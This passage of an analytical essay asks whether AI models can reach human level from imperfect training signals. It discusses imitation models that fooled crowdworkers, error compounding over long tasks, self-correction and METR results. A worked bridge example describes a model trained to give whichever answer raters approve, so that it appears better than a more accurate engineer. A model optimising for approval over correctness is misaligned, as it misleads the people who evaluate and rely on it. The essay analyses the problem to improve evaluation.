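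The experiment doesn't show that imitation has a fixed ceiling. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions, its score rose to 27%, closing about two thirds of the gap. Larger starting models also did better. They explain that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that their imitation data was around a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. The models are now very old, but the study is still a clear case of people mistakenly judging a model to be nearly as good as ChatGPT.

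### When the judges also do the training

Gudibande and colleagues trained their models to copy ChatGPT, so the crowdworkers' mistakes affected only the evaluation. The problem is worse when people who make the same mistakes also supply the training signal.

Suppose 100 bridges each have one real fault. Raters recognise the real fault on 80, but on the other 20 they are all sure the handrail is to blame. Before training, a model names the real fault half the time and the handrail the other half. Training then teaches it to give whichever answer the raters approve of. An engineer, by comparison, finds the real fault on 90% of the bridges in each group and names the handrail for the rest.

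| | Correct | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 50% | 50% |
| Model after training | 80% | 100% |
| Engineer | 90% | 74% |

Training made the model considerably better, so the raters were useful. But they would now conclude that the model is far better than the engineer, when it is worse. Adding more raters of the same kind would only increase confidence in this wrong conclusion.

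Block saw a similar circularity in the Turing test. If we ask judges whether a machine is intelligent, instead of whether it is human, and define intelligence as whatever persuades them, their verdict can't be wrong and we learn only their opinion. We can avoid this circularity by using evidence that doesn't come from the people who did the training. In the bridge example, specialists with enough time could inspect the 20 disputed bridges, or someone could load a few of them until they fail.

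### Small errors in long tasks

Even work that is nearly always right may not be good enough for a long task. If each step has an independent chance e of going wrong, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

If each step is 99% reliable, 100 steps all succeed 37% of the time. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, used this argument in 2023 against models that write one token at a time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) summarise his reasoning and argue that its assumptions are false.

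The same formula would apply to an engineer who made a mistake in 1% of steps and never checked anything. People finish long projects because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. The argument is therefore a reason to place models below human level only if they make more mistakes than people or are worse at correcting them. If a system corrects a fixed share of its mistakes before they do damage, its chance of success changes as follows.

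| Steps | No errors repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A system that repairs nine in ten of its errors can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The errors it misses still add up, so it will fail at a long enough task unless a later check can catch them.

Arbuzov and colleagues add that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could go wrong, each with a 1% error rate, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% under the original formula. But if the share stays at 9%, accuracy still declines exponentially with length, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decline requires the number of important tokens to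 grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they haven't tested this on a single set of tasks.

Theory allows a wide range of outcomes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) borrows results from research on imitation in robots and other agents. With an average error of ε per step over T steps, the total error is Tε if errors don't build on one another, and can be as large as T²ε if they do. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is anywhere from one error to a hundred. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more formal version of the pessimistic case. It compares the model's output with a reference text and assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

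*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), which proposes an "erasable" form of reinforcement learning, points out that a model can't remove a token after writing it. But the model can write that its last step was wrong and redo it, and an agent can delete a file and start over.

To correct a mistake, a model has to notice it and then act on it. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) cites evidence that a model's internal states can reveal when its earlier output is wrong. It also suggests that the model may respond by producing more wrong output, as if that were now the task. Next-token prediction could encourage this, since a text with one mistake often contains others. Rewarding correct final answers encourages models to correct their mistakes instead, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to recheck its steps when trained this way.

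METR's results on long tasks don't fit the simple formula. If Claude Opus 4.6 made uncorrected mistakes at a constant rate, its success would fall from 80% on 70-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of about 3.6 hours. METR's estimate for 50% success is 12 hours, and even the low end of its range is well above 3.6 hours. This is only suggestive, because the tasks vary in difficulty, which would also make success fall more slowly.

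Formal proofs are clearer evidence that systems can correct their own errors. A system that left even a tiny rate of errors uncorrected could hardly have produced OpenAI's 1.2-million-line Lean proof. But no checker as reliable as Lean exists for research plans or explanations. A system that can't tell a good plan from a bad one can't fix the bad one, so how much errors compound in such work depends on how well the system learned to judge quality from the proxies it was trained on.

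### Which kind of human level?

The "good enough" argument succeeds for passing as a person, because the whole task is to be convincing. GPT-4.5 convinced untrained judges in short typed conversations. Jones and Bergen didn't test the harder task of convincing an expert for several hours.

If human-level intelligence means matching people's results, the argument is half right. A model's work can be imperfect, because competent people also make mistakes, and a model trained on a faulty proxy can still outperform them. But the ChatGPT imitators showed that convincing work isn't enough. Showing that a model is at human level in this sense requires a measure that doesn't depend on its ability to impress, and tasks long enough for uncorrected errors to matter. Contest mathematics easily meets the first condition, but explaining why a bridge is unsafe meets it only if the marker knows the real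 fault.

The argument doesn't succeed for the ability to learn as flexibly as a person does, and from as little data. We can't tell from good performance how much data a system needed to reach it. Block's machine could converse sensibly for an hour without learning anything. Evolution produced fast learners from a crude criterion, but learning quickly directly helped animals survive. Next-token prediction rewards fast learning only where later parts of a text depend on something new in the earlier parts.
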